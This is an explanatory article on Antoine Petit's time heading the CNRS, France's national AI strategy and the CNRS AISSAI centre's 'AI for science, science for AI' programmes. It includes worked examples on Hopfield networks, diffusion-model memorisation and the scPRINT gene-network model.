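# Antoine Petit and the CNRS AISSAI centre: AI for science and science for AI

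## Petit, the CNRS and the choice of AI as a priority, 2018–2021

Antoine Petit is a French computer scientist who headed the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national centre for scientific research, from January 2018 to February 2026. The CNRS is a public body that does research in nearly every discipline, from particle physics to sociology, mostly in laboratories it runs with universities. During Petit's first term, the CNRS made artificial intelligence one of six "societal challenges" in its contract with the French state. In November 2021 it launched an AI centre called AISSAI, short for "AI for Science, Science for AI".

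### From program verification to Inria

Petit studied mathematics, took a doctorate in computer science at the Université Paris-Diderot and taught for some twenty years, from 1994 as a professor at the École normale supérieure in Cachan. He specialised in formal methods for specifying and verifying parallel real-time systems, according to *Antoine Petit*, a biographical page from CIFAR, the Canadian research institute on whose AI advisory committee he sits. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification, whereas ordinary testing only tries the program on examples. Petit mostly used transition systems, which describe the states a system can be in and the moves between them. One then checks that no sequence of moves ends in a forbidden state, however the steps of the parallel parts interleave. In a real-time system the moves also have deadlines,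 so a correct answer that arrives late is an error. This work is some distance from machine learning, where nobody writes down the rule that the program follows.

Petit moved into research management in the early 2000s, first at the research ministry and then, from 2004, at the CNRS, where he directed the department for information and communication sciences. In 2006 he left for Inria, the national institute for computer science and applied mathematics. He ran its Paris-Rocquencourt centre, then became deputy chief executive in 2010 and head of the institute in October 2014.

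AI was already a large subject at Inria. The institute's white paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which Bertrand Braunschweig coordinated, drew on 45 researchers from Inria and its partners. According to the blog post *Les hauts et les bas du plan France intelligence artificielle*, Petit also led the national France IA plan of 2017, alongside the mathematician Cédric Villani and the entrepreneur Rand Hindi. The plan drew on the views of 559 people.

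President Emmanuel Macron appointed Petit to head the CNRS on 24 January 2018. Petit's second term began in February 2022 and ended on 8 February 2026, leaving the post vacant, as a deputy recalled at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale (2026).

### A body with every discipline, in ten departments

When Petit arrived, the CNRS had about 31,600 staff, 11,000 of them tenured researchers. Its budget was 3.2 billion euros, a quarter of French public spending on civilian research according to the news site European Scientist. The CNRS is divided by discipline into ten institutes, including one each for physics, mathematics and ecology. AI fits most naturally in INS2I, the institute for computer science. Nearly all CNRS laboratories are joint research units (UMRs), where CNRS and university staff work together under two or more parent bodies.

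The CNRS employs both mathematicians and biologists, which should make work across disciplines easier, but each laboratory answers mainly to one institute and most recruitment runs through disciplinary committees. According to the CNRS's *Contrat d'objectifs et de performance 2019-2023* (2020), the agreement Petit's team negotiated with the state, more than 40 per cent of laboratories also had a secondary institute. The CNRS thought this was "probably too many", because most of those laboratories complained that the secondary institute gave them little money or attention.

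The partnership with universities creates another difficulty. Petit told deputies in January 2018 that some units have five or six parent bodies, and the state had given each parent a performance indicator based on the contracts it managed. When a joint laboratory won a large industrial contract, its parents therefore had good reason to fight over who would handle the money.

### What Petit told parliament in January 2018

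Before appointing the head of the CNRS, the French president must consult a committee in each chamber of parliament. The two committees can block the choice if three fifths of the votes cast are against it. Petit appeared before the deputies on 16 January and the senators the next morning. The deputies backed him by 37 votes to none, with one abstention. In the Senate, 25 members took part and all 16 valid votes were in favour.

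Interdisciplinary work was the second of the six priorities Petit presented, after basic research. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation* (2018), he argued that the CNRS ought to be "the champion of interdisciplinarity", since it was the only research body with teams in almost all the major fields, but said that it was not quite that. He wanted one national policy rather than a federation of institutes "working in silos".

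His remedy was for the CNRS to form mixed teams for a fixed period, with members staying attached to their home units. He explained that anyone who wanted biologists and mathematicians on one team would not ask either group to move into the other's laboratory. The joint unit would remain the basic cell of the organisation.

AI came up by name only once before the deputies, in a long list of questions on which the CNRS could advise politicians and the public. The list also included "smart territories", food, global warming, vaccines and radicalisation, and Petit thought all these subjects called for several disciplines. He came closer to discussing a risk of AI when a deputy asked about fake news. He answered that any image or soundtrack could be forged, and that anyone could be made to appear to say any nonsense. He thought it "dramatic" that French adolescents received no real digital education.

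The senators asked Petit about AI more directly. In the record published by the Sénat (2018), Marie-Pierre Monier asked what place he would give to AI research and what the field might do to society. The committee's chair, Catherine Morin-Desailly, then reminded him of a remark from his Inria years that France was a champion at producing reports on AI but did not invest enough in the research. She asked how he would persuade decision-makers to act.

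In his answer, which included no plan or sum of money, Petit said he would not aim to promote his own disciplines at the CNRS, and hoped that honesty would not push him into penalising them. He said digital technology now affected every large field of science, including the humanities. Scientists alone should not settle the ethical questions, in his view, and Asia, the United States and Europe would settle them differently. He gave the example of cochlear implants, which let people born deaf hear. Nobody could object to that, he said, but the line between repairing a human being and augmenting one was thin.

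Petit said that the predecessor of Parcoursup, the new national platform for university admissions, had been neither fair nor unfair, since it only carried out political choices. He said the same applied to AI: "fundamentally, an algorithm does what it is told to do". He thought transparency mattered, but that publishing the source code would explain little to most people because it was so technical.

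This is right for an admissions system, where politicians set the criteria, programmers write them into code, and anyone competent can check the code against the criteria. It is also the view one would expect from a specialist in verification. But it fits a trained neural network badly, because the designers choose the data and the objective, and the rule that training produces may surprise them. Two years later the CNRS itself described the best-performing algorithms as hard to interpret and short of theoretical foundations.

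There are few statements on AI by Petit from before the end of 2021, and the fullest are from these two hearings. He warned of forgery, opaque public decisions and a public that understood too little to judge either. These dangers all come from what people do with the technology, and he did not mention systems behaving in ways their designers did not intend.

### The national strategy and the CNRS's share of it

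His complaint about reports had some basis. OPECST, the parliamentary office for science and technology, had unanimously adopted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017) in March of that year, and France Stratégie, the government's planning agency, had a working group on the economic and social effects of AI. The France IA plan, which Petit helped to lead, was part of the same series of initiatives. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe then gave Villani, by then a deputy, a six-month mission from September 2017. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) delivered another report, with their proposals, the following March; Marc Schoenauer was a research director at Inria. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès*, Villani later described the mission as the prelude to the national AI strategy that President Macron announced at the end of that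 month.

This time, funding and computing equipment followed the decision to make AI a priority. According to its January 2021 booklet, *L'intelligence artificielle au CNRS*, the CNRS was a partner in all four of the interdisciplinary AI institutes (3IA) that the state selected in April 2019. MIAI, in Grenoble, brought computer scientists and mathematicians together with seismologists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers. ANITI, whose scientific director was the CNRS researcher Nicholas Asher, worked on certifying critical systems and on fairness.

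Of the 40 individual AI chairs that the state announced in December 2019, 27 went to people in joint research units. That figure is a fair measure of where French AI research happens, but a less reliable one of what the CNRS itself contributes, because it shares those units with universities and other bodies. The CNRS profiled Éric Gaussier, the director of MIAI, in the same booklet, though he was a professor at the Université Grenoble Alpes.

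The most tangible result was Jean Zay, a supercomputer at the CNRS's computing centre IDRIS, on the Saclay plateau south of Paris. It is named after the education minister who created the CNRS with the physicist Jean Perrin. GENCI, the national body for high-performance computing, bought it in 2019, and it was inaugurated in January 2020. Its designers wanted one machine to serve both scientists running simulations, who needed many ordinary processors, and people training neural networks, who needed graphics processors. It had 1,528 nodes with ordinary processors only and another 261 with four graphics processors each, or 1,044 graphics processors in all. In this first configuration, it could perform 13.9 million billion operations a second.

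GENCI also created a separate procedure, Dynamic Access, for allocating computing time to AI researchers. The CNRS, Inria and the atomic energy commission CEA were to coordinate a network of engineers to help those researchers adapt their code.

### AI twice over in the 2019–2023 contract

The CNRS and the state set the organisation's goals in a multi-year objectives contract. The 21 October 2019 draft of the CNRS's *Contrat d'objectifs et de performance 2019-2023* (2019) did not yet include indicators, which the CNRS still had to negotiate with the ministry. The final version dates from January 2020. AI has two distinct roles in the contract.

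AI was one of about forty scientific priorities, most of which belonged to a discipline. The CNRS placed the foundations of AI (models, data and algorithms) under "digital". It noted that the most effective algorithms were vulnerable to attack and hard to interpret, yet already had a role in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. Its five-year aim was to help "pierce the mysteries of deep learning" and to develop robust, explainable algorithms. It described these as problems for mathematics and the information sciences and did not include physics, which would later be important to the idea of "Science for AI". Yet Rémi Bardenet, a CNRS researcher with one of the AI chairs, was already using random processes from statistical physics to build sampling algorithms for machine learning.

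AI is also third in the contract's list of six societal challenges, after climate change and educational inequalities and before health and environment, territories of the future, and energy transition. The CNRS promised a coordinated effort by all ten institutes on these challenges. Alain Schuhl, its deputy chief executive for science, later told the CNRS website that the organisation had not explicitly included societal challenges in its contract before. AI differs from the others on the list because it is as much a product of research as a problem that research might help with. The CNRS (2023) made a similar distinction when it grouped AI with climate change among the challenges that science had revealed or was driving, and described the energy transition as one that science could shed light on.

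Four lines of action went with the AI challenge:

- basic research on AI, with an emphasis on responsible, safe and less energy-hungry systems;
- interdisciplinary research on the effects of AI and digital technology;
- closer links between AI and the digital humanities, with social scientists on the bodies that regulate AI;
- work with companies, projects on questions such as security and transport, and agreements between pairs of institutes to put AI at the service of the CNRS's other sciences.

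The last clause of the last line describes what was later called "AI for science". The CNRS envisaged programs that could search the scientific literature at scale, combine it with data from sensors and experiments, and so suggest new hypotheses to test. It called such methods powerful accelerators of research, but warned that they reopened old questions about reproducibility and proof. Elsewhere, the contract presents AI as a tool for designing materials, modelling ecosystems and studying living cells.

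As a scientific priority, AI was a subject for specialists, with a claim on their institutes' budgets, but listing it as a societal challenge too made it a concern for researchers in every field, including chemists and historians who would never publish in an AI journal. Petit had told the senators that he would not favour his own disciplines, and the second listing was one way to give AI a large place without reserving it for computer scientists.

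It is unclear how much force AI's status as a priority had. The CNRS planned to devote two thirds of its competitive research support to its forty or so scientific priorities combined. It also planned to increase the share of permanent researchers recruited on themes linked to the six challenges by 10 per cent a year. Neither target set a figure for AI alone. The CNRS also warned that it lacked the money for some of its goals, and hoped that a future research funding law would provide it.

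The general measures were probably more useful for mixed teams. A fifth of each year's permanent recruits were to support projects between institutes. The PRIME programme, which had paid for a doctoral student on each of 80 interdisciplinary projects in 2019, was to grow to about a hundred projects a year. Each challenge was to have a call for proposals at least every two years, and according to the CNRS's *Societal challenges* page, all six had at least one.

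Not all ten institutes saw themselves in the AI challenge at first. Minutes from November 2019 on the website of C3N (2024), which coordinates the heads of the CNRS's scientific committees, show that the ecology institute counted itself in four of the six challenges, and that AI was one of the two it left out. The CNRS formed a working group across institutes for the AI challenge, ActuIA reported, and the proposal for the multidisciplinary centre that became AISSAI came during the contract period.

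## The AISSAI centre from launch to permanent unit, 2021–2024

The CNRS's working group on the AI challenge started in early 2020 and took nearly two years to reach its main proposal, an AI centre to serve all ten institutes. The CNRS launched AISSAI at the end of November 2021. Jamal Atif of INS2I, the computer science institute, and Alexandre Legris, deputy scientific director of the chemistry institute, coordinated the AI challenge. ActuIA quoted both in its report on the launch.

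They justified both halves of the name, arguing first that massive data and more complex algorithms would change how every field produces knowledge, including at the CNRS. They also said other sciences had "a role to play in developing AI", because AI lacked theoretical foundations, its algorithms used more and more energy, and the public rightly wanted programs that someone could interpret and audit for discrimination. Their examples were the social sciences and statistical physics, which works out how large collections of particles behave from the rules for single ones. The 2019–2023 contract had not given physics this role.

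CNRS documents give different starting dates for the AISSAI centre. Jalal Fadili, its director, says it started in November 2021. The CNRS's *Plan IA* (2022), a set of slides for the mathematics institute's scientific council, puts the start at the end of December, although the ActuIA report it cites gives November. A CNRS booklet from March 2026 gives 2022.

The government had presented the second phase of its AI strategy earlier that November, with 2.22 billion euros over five years. Half was for training and a tenth for research and technology transfer. The main research programme, which the CNRS was to run with Inria and the CEA, had 134 million euros and covered subjects such as frugal AI (AI that needs little data or energy), trustworthy AI and the mathematics behind AI. Most of this was research on AI itself, so it offered less to a biologist or historian who wanted to use AI or had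 something to contribute to it.

### Few specialists, and a figure of 1,120

ActuIA also reported a practical reason for the centre. Only 1,120 people in France were able to deal with theoretical or applied questions in AI, so scientists in other disciplines first had to learn its methods and limits. New research questions would then come out of that.

The figure of 1,120 comes from a map of AI laboratories in a booklet that the CNRS published in January 2021, ten months before the launch. It counts researchers and university academics working on AI in CNRS laboratories, not in France as a whole. It leaves out people in companies and in public laboratories with no link to the CNRS and, going by the heading, engineers and doctoral students. The English edition of January 2022 gives the same total, so the CNRS had probably not recounted.

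The country therefore had more specialists than that, though how many more is unknown. The argument for the centre still holds within the CNRS. According to its *Rapport d'activité 2022*, more than 120,000 people worked in its laboratories, across all kinds of staff. The 1,120 would be about one in a hundred of them.

### A centre without walls

For its first two years, AISSAI had no building and was not a CNRS unit. It relied on MITI, the CNRS office for interdisciplinary initiatives, which had financial support from the research ministry. MITI planned a call for projects in 2022 to fund researchers' moves between laboratories or pairs of doctoral theses in two disciplines.

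Fadili is a professor at ENSICAEN, an engineering school in Caen. According to the CNRS, he works on optimisation, statistical learning and inverse problems, which involve recovering an image or signal from imperfect measurements. He was also a scientific officer at INS2I when the CNRS interviewed him for its 2023 article *The AISSAI centre*. "We are neither a research organisation nor a university", he said. The centre's aim was to get people from different sciences to talk to each other and to promote international exchanges at the highest level.

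He described AI as a "disruptive means of conducting science" that speeds up discovery and crosses the boundaries between disciplines. This supports the first half of the slogan, AI for science. The second half, science for AI, is clearer in the CNRS's official description of the centre, *The Artificial intelligence for science, science for artificial intelligence (AISSAI) center*. According to that page, contact between fields should spread machine learning and also help AI research, which needs it to make progress on explainability (being able to give the reasons for a program's output), frugality, and building expert knowledge into programs.

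According to an early presentation by AISSAI, the centre's executive committee consists of a director, a deputy director and a project manager. A steering committee of 12 represents all the CNRS institutes, and Fadili said that these representatives came from joint research units. The centre also has an international advisory board of ten. The presentation names eight of them, including the physicist Jesse Thaler of MIT and the ecologist Tanya Berger-Wolf of Ohio State University, and labels each with one or two CNRS institutes. None is labelled with the biology institute or the humanities and social sciences institute, which leaves a gap unless the other two seats were meant for those institutes.

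Besides its thematic programmes, the centre has three ways of getting people from different fields to work together. Its fellowships are for researchers from foreign academic institutions, who spend 12 or 24 months on their own project in a CNRS laboratory. *AISSAI*, a late 2024 presentation by Julien Donini, says that the offer includes postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students, visitors and travel, and that fellows must take a full part in the centre's scientific life in return. Fadili hoped that the visits would "sow the seeds of future scientific collaborations".

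The second was to place AI engineers on projects in other disciplines. AISSAI does this with INS2I, now called CNRS Informatics, which manages a network of such engineers. By March 2026 the network had 20 engineers at five sites, seven of whom helped users of the Jean Zay supercomputer. It had given advanced support to 86 research projects since 2021. These numbers are for the whole network, and the CNRS does not give AISSAI's share.

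The third was to host teams from several disciplines, each working on one scientific problem. According to Gabriel Peyré's *AISSAI center* (2024), the teams could grow out of a thematic programme or a fellowship, or come from an open call. AISSAI has no rooms, so hosting presumably means funding and coordinating a team whose members work elsewhere.

### The Institut Henri Poincaré and IVADO

Fadili wanted AISSAI to become "an IHP for AI", modelled on the Institut Henri Poincaré (IHP) in Paris, which the CNRS runs with Sorbonne Université. Mathematicians have gone there for lectures and meetings since 1928, and it now invites them from around the world for programmes of about three months on one subject. The people it brings together and the subjects it chooses make it influential without the need for a large research staff.

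AISSAI's thematic programmes follow this pattern closely. But the IHP has a building, with lecture halls and a library, where visitors meet without anyone arranging it, while AISSAI has to borrow a place for every event. The IHP also serves a single discipline, whose members share a vocabulary and a standard of proof. A particle physicist and a historian who both use neural networks have much less in common, so AISSAI's programmes are probably harder to run.

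The centre's first large foreign partner was IVADO, a Quebec consortium for AI research and training. Its director visited the CNRS in May 2023, and the two sides then drew up a roadmap for several years of cooperation. Donini listed working groups on neuroscience, materials and molecule discovery, environmental sciences, and "human in the loop" AI, in which a person takes part in the system's decisions. The universities of Chicago, Oxford and Tokyo had also approached AISSAI.

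Two of these subjects match IVADO's project R3AI. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's summary, *Université de Montréal*, describes work with cognitive neuroscientists to narrow the gap between AI and human intelligence, and efforts to make the search for useful new molecules faster and cheaper. The Canadian government gave R3AI 124.5 million Canadian dollars, according to *Université de Montréal*, a university announcement republished by India Education Diary. The CNRS mentioned that AISSAI was involved in the winning project. This is a sign of recognition but weak evidence of AISSAI's resources, because the fund supports Canadian institutions.

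It is hard to tell how much the cooperation produced. AISSAI's slides (2025) describe a five-year programme with the same roadmap "currently under implementation" and the same working groups as a year earlier, but list no joint results. IVADO also ran an exchange semester with Inria, another French partner, that paid for research stays in both France and Quebec. The partners marked the end of its first edition in December 2025 and extended the scheme, according to IVADO's *France–Quebec Collaborations in AI* (2025).

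### A support and research unit from January 2024

On 1 January 2024 AISSAI became a support and research unit (UAR), the same status as the IHP. A UAR serves other laboratories and has its own budget and staff. AISSAI is UAR 2036, and the institutes for computer science and for mathematics oversee it.

Peyré's slides date the change to January 2023, which must be a mistake. The CNRS article in which Fadili looked forward to the new status mentions the IVADO visit of May 2023 as a past event and says the change will take place on 1 January 2024. AISSAI's own chronology from November 2025 also gives 1 January 2024.

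With its own budget and staff, the centre could in principle plan several years ahead without depending on another office's calls for projects. Little else changed. In November 2025 it still had no premises, and its staff worked at CNRS Informatics.

The new status also changed the balance between disciplines. AISSAI is meant for all ten institutes, but only those for computer science and mathematics have formal authority over the unit, while the other eight take part through the steering committee. Computer science and mathematics are the obvious choices to run an AI centre, but their researchers also need the least persuading that AI matters.

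AISSAI's budget and headcount are not public. Neither the CNRS article that announced the new unit nor AISSAI's 2025 presentation gives either figure. The three-member executive committee suggests a small team, but it predates the change of status. Without these figures, it is unclear whether the CNRS gave the centre the means to "change scale", as Fadili wanted, or mainly a more secure legal status.

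### Petit's promise of no new structures

Petit went before the deputies again on 2 February 2022, as the candidate for a second term. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he called the CNRS's potential for interdisciplinarity the first of its three strengths. He proposed to develop it through projects and objects of study, "sans pour autant créer de nouvelles structures" (without creating new structures). He also wanted a programme on data that would draw on the experience of the institutes.

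As in 2018, he warned that a "big machine" like the CNRS could easily slip into silos. He thought the way to get people to cooperate was to give them concrete subjects, and that telling them how to do it in theory was no use. He also insisted on strong disciplines, arguing that mixing two bottles of cheap wine does not make a great one.

Petit mentioned AI twice. He listed it last among the six societal challenges, then returned to it in a defence of basic research. Nobody fifty years earlier could have known all the consequences of AI or of the rise of computing, he said, and the same was now true of quantum technology. He did not mention AISSAI, which the CNRS had launched about two months before and which had appeared on the slides for its mathematicians' council the previous day. The deputies backed him by 21 votes to 2.

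The launch report and the CNRS's 2023 article on the centre do not quote Petit. In his interview for the 2021 annual report, he praised the CNRS's ability to bring disciplines together on joint projects but did not mention AI. The list of the year's events beside the interview has two entries for November, on open science and on the two-hundredth joint laboratory with a company, but none on AISSAI. In the 2022 interview, AI comes up only as the theme of one of nine events the CNRS organised during France's presidency of the Council of the European Union.

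Petit did not explain or defend either half of the slogan in any of these interviews, though they were short and he was answering other questions. Atif and Legris, and then Fadili, made the arguments for the centre, and their views should not be attributed to Petit. His own remarks support the general idea of a place where disciplines meet over concrete problems.

Whether Petit kept his promise depends on what he meant by a structure. Almost two years after he ruled out new ones, the CNRS created this unit, which has a number, a director, a budget and staff, and so is a structure in the ordinary sense. He had a good reason to avoid new structures, though he did not give it himself, because every permanent unit adds a fixed cost. At the hearing where he made the promise, he complained that salaries took more than 84 per cent of the CNRS's state subsidy and that it had lost about 3,000 posts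 paid from that subsidy since 2010.

In his defence, the CNRS had been running the centre since 2021, before he made the promise, and the new status gave it a legal form. AISSAI is also not a laboratory itself. Its fellows work in existing CNRS laboratories and its programmes last a few months, an arrangement close to the temporary mixed teams he had recommended in 2018. He kept his promise if he meant that he would not set up new research institutes or move scientists out of their home units.

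The second reading fits the rest of his speech better, because he was contrasting structures with projects that bring existing teams together. But the conversion suggests that projects alone had not been enough. After two years of relying on MITI's tools and money, AISSAI needed its own budget and staff to do what its director wanted.

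## What each half of the slogan means in research

Thematic programmes have been AISSAI's most visible work. When the centre launched, ActuIA wrote that it would invite leading researchers to map each programme's field and report on how it might develop. Hundreds of people have probably attended since, but the public record is mostly slides, recordings and course material.

### Statistical physics and causality, 2022–2023

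The centre began in 2022 with statistical physics and machine learning. A workshop that October dealt with sampling, or drawing typical states of a system from a complicated probability distribution. About 80 people registered, half of them online, according to *Machine Learning Assisted Sampling* (Gabrié, 2023). They included physicists, chemists and applied mathematicians working on molecules, the climate or protein sequences.

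Many participants wanted to study rare events. A molecule may switch from one shape to another so rarely that a simulation long enough to catch the switch takes too much computing time. A function called the committor gives, for each state, the chance that the molecule will reach the new shape before it falls back to the old one. Anyone who knew this function could steer the simulation towards the switch, but it depends on a huge number of variables. The participants discussed whether neural networks could learn it from data. The same mathematics applies to predicting whether a storm will become a hurricane.

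Gabrié concluded that machine learning had helped compress descriptions of complex systems, solve some of their equations and speed up sampling. A generative model can propose new states, and a standard algorithm can accept or reject them so that the sample is still correct in the long run. However, researchers must already know roughly where the important states are, which is a serious limit when the aim is to discover them.

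All of this was AI for science, although Atif and Legris had named statistical physics at the launch as a science that could help AI. A summer school at Les Houches, in the French Alps, covered science for AI in July 2022. According to the Les Houches *Summer School on Statistical Physics and Machine Learning* page, it put "a special focus on methods of statistical physics". Its lecture notes, published in SciPost's *Les Houches Summer School Lecture Notes*, are the most substantial publication connected with the programme, but AISSAI's part in them was small. According to slides from IN2P3 (2022), the CNRS institute for nuclear and particle physics, the centre supported such schools by giving them its label.

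The 2023 programme was on causality. Leite (2023), in *Highlights from the First CNRS AISSAI Thematic Quarter on Causality*, used an example to explain why machine learning needs causal reasoning. A program trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Leite presented a definition in which X causes Y if changing X, with everything else held constant, changes Y.

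For a medical treatment, the average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same patient. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing groups that differ only by chance. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that they have measured every factor that affects both who gets the treatment and how patients fare. They cannot prove this from the records alone, so a better algorithm does not remove the difficulty.

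The organisers held three symposiums and two schools between March and September, according to the programme's website, *A Thematic Quarter on Causality*. They also spent a week with companies on two practical problems, finding causes in sequential data and estimating how much marketing changes what customers do. Three weeks after the last school, a national research project on causality and AI, CAUSALI-T-AI, held an informal kick-off. The project runs until 2029 and lists the AISSAI programme among its events. The programme may have helped the project's members work together, but the national research agency funded the project, and the members could well have planned it earlier.

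### The two infinites and supercomputing, 2023–2026

French physicists call the very small and the very large "the two infinites", and IN2P3 organised the programme of that name on AI in particle physics and cosmology. It began in July 2023 with a hackathon in Fréjus, which, according to Donini, produced three machine learning projects. A week-long introductory school for students, engineers and physicists followed in October.

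Three research workshops followed. The first, in Paris and Saclay in November 2023, was about uncertainty. A physicist who uses a neural network to pick out collisions cannot claim a discovery without knowing how far the network's errors might have shifted the result. The programme of *Artificial Intelligence and the Uncertainty challenge in Fundamental Physics* (2023) included a talk on lessons from the HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge, a competition on this problem. In March 2024 a meeting near Clermont-Ferrand dealt with anomaly detection, which can flag unusual events even when no theory has predicted them.

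The last workshop, in Toulouse in autumn 2024, was about combining different kinds of data in one model. AISSAI gave the example of LISA, a gravitational wave detector that will pick up overlapping signals from black holes and pairs of stars. Researchers might train a separate model for each type of source, then have the models analyse the data together. The organisers expected the first models of this kind to be small enough for academic laboratories to train, "nowhere near, say, ChatGPT". They said they would write a paper with the participants' input, but it does not seem to have appeared.

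AISSAI also ran a programme on AI and the digital humanities, though fewer public records of it exist. In 2026 it turned to high-performance computing, together with NumPEx, the national programme for exascale computers, which can do a billion billion operations a second. The opening conference, in March at the Institut Henri Poincaré, was partly about a shortage of data. Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, need many examples, but in some sciences each simulation takes too much computing power to repeat often, or produces more data than anyone can store. One panel was titled "Foundation models for Science: myth or a reality?"

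A more technical workshop followed in Toulouse in May. According to AISSAI's *HACE* page, it covered neural networks that replace part of a simulation. Physics-informed networks are one type, trained with a penalty for answers that violate the known equations. A panel discussed how to compare such methods fairly with conventional solvers, which matters because a fast network is little use if its errors are too large. A third event, in Grenoble in June, covered inverse problems, which are Fadili's field. LIG's *AISSAI/GAP 2026 Workshop* (2026) page lists the event's aims and speakers, but none of the three meetings seems to have published its conclusions.

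### The Hopfield network

Most of these events were about using AI in other sciences. The classic example of another science contributing ideas to AI is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks. That year's chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, for the protein structure program AlphaFold, and to David Baker. AISSAI's November 2025 slides called the two prizes "a perfect illustration of the cross-fertilization between AI and science".

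Hopfield's network stores a pattern and can recover it from a damaged copy. He borrowed the mathematics from magnets, in which each atom acts like a small needle that points up or down and pulls on the others. In the network, each unit i has a state sᵢ of 1 or −1, and a weight wᵢⱼ links it to unit j. The energy of the whole network is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum runs over all i and j, and the factor of one half corrects for counting each pair twice. A positive weight lowers the energy when two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ.

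Suppose four units store the pattern ξ = (1, 1, −1, −1). The weights are wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ/4, with wᵢᵢ = 0 so that no unit acts on itself. Units 1 and 2 have the same value, so the weight between them is ¼, as it is between units 3 and 4. The other four pairs have a weight of −¼. In the stored state, each of the six pairs contributes −¼ to the energy, so E = −1.5.

Now flip the first unit, which gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include this unit now contribute +¼ each and the other three still contribute −¼, so E = 0. To update a unit, one adds up the states of the others, multiplied by their weights, and gives the unit the sign of the total. For the first unit this is

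¼ × 1 + (−¼) × (−1) + (−¼) × (−1) = ¾

The total is positive, so the unit goes back to 1. This single update restores the pattern and returns the energy to −1.5. Updating any of the other three units first would have changed nothing, because their totals already had the right sign.

With symmetric weights and one update at a time, the energy can never rise, so the network settles in a state that no single update can change. But this may be the wrong state. The mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an energy of −1.5, and if the first two units are both wrong, the order of the updates determines which state the network reaches. A larger network can store several patterns by adding their weights, but too many will interfere with each other. In the 1980s physicists used the replica method, a technique from the study of disordered magnets, to calculate a limit of about 0.14 random patterns per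 unit.

Hinton and his colleagues made the network's updates random, with low-energy states the most likely, so that it could learn a probability distribution from examples. This network, the Boltzmann machine, is named after one of the founders of statistical physics. The chemistry prize illustrates the other half of the slogan, AI for science, but not as neatly. Baker won for designing proteins by computer, which he had begun with physical models well before the recent advances in AI, so the CNRS simplified when it wrote that all three chemists had won for their use of AI.

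### Why diffusion models generalise before they memorise

Physicists also try to explain AI systems that already work, such as diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and have a neural network predict that noise. A network that predicted the noise perfectly on its training images could only reproduce those images. Physicists want to explain why, in practice, diffusion models trained on enough data mostly generate new ones.

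In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Tony Bonnaire, Raphaël Urfin, Giulio Biroli and Marc Mézard looked for the explanation in the training process. The first three work at the physics laboratory of the École normale supérieure in Paris, which lists the CNRS among its parent bodies. Mézard is at Bocconi University in Milan.

The researchers trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they had each network generate 10,000 faces, then measured the faces' quality and counted the copies. They counted a face as a copy if its distance from the closest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second closest.

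With a network of four million parameters, the faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies of training images appeared later, after roughly 300 steps per image in the dataset, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, the network generates good new faces, and this window widens as the dataset grows. The same figures imply that the window closes at around 330 images, below which a network starts to copy before its faces reach their best quality.

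Memorisation came later with more images even when the team used the whole dataset at every step, so that the network processed every image equally often. This ruled out the obvious explanation that the delay occurs because the network processes each image less often in a larger dataset. The team also varied the network's size from one to sixteen million parameters, and larger networks reached both stages sooner.

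Their explanation is that neural networks learn smooth functions first. The general features of faces form a smooth function, whereas reproducing individual images requires a very jagged one, which takes longer to learn. To test this mathematically, they studied a simpler network in which only the second of two layers learns, so they could solve the training equations exactly. When the network is much larger than the dataset, its learning speeds fall into two separate groups. The fast learning improves performance on new data, and the time it takes does not depend on the number of examples. The slow learning fits the quirks of the training set and takes time in proportion to the number of examples. One of their derivations used the replica method, on which Mézard co-wrote a book in 1987.

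For someone training a diffusion model, the practical advice is to collect more data or stop training early. But the experiments used small images, and the exact theory assumes data with a simple bell-shaped distribution. The main experiments also used a simpler training algorithm than most real systems, but a test on artificial data with the usual algorithm also showed the two timescales.

This is science for AI done partly in a CNRS laboratory, but there is no sign that AISSAI supported it. Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge the Paris AI institute PR[AI]RIE, an Italian programme with European money, and computing time from GENCI and IDRIS. The closest connection to AISSAI is that Biroli and Mézard both lectured at the 2022 Les Houches school.

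### Genes, galaxies and wildlife

AISSAI's examples of AI for science include scPRINT, a foundation model for gene activity in single cells. Its developers were Jérémie Kalfon, Jules Samaran, Gabriel Peyré and Laura Cantini, from laboratories that the CNRS shares with the Institut Pasteur and the École normale supérieure. Peyré, a mathematician who has also presented AISSAI to other researchers, works on both halves of the slogan. In the CNRS's March 2026 booklet, he argued that new mathematical theories would help people understand deep neural networks and reduce the resources they need, and said that he applied these approaches to genomics.

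Genes affect one another's activity, and biologists draw these influences as links in a network of genes. Testing every link in a laboratory would take far too long. In *scPRINT*, Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the links from measurements of how much RNA each gene produces in a cell. They trained their model on more than 50 million cells from a public database, covering several species and many diseases. Training the medium-sized version took 48 hours on a single graphics processor, which is within reach of an ordinary biology laboratory.

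The model had three tasks during training:

- restore a cell's full measurements after the researchers had removed some of the RNA counts;
- compress the cell into a short list of numbers and reconstruct its gene activity from that list alone;
- predict labels such as the cell's type, the patient's disease and sex, and the sequencing machine.

None of these tasks gives the model the gene network. The researchers assume that a model must learn which genes are related to fill in missing measurements well. They then infer the network from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each gene influences the model's representation of the others.

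Kalfon and colleagues compared scPRINT with four other methods on 26 cell types from the kidney, retina and colon. The main reference was a database of about 90,000 known links, mostly from the scientific literature. They report that scPRINT beat the other methods on most of their tests of gene networks. It was also competitive at cleaning up noisy data and identifying cell types without further training.

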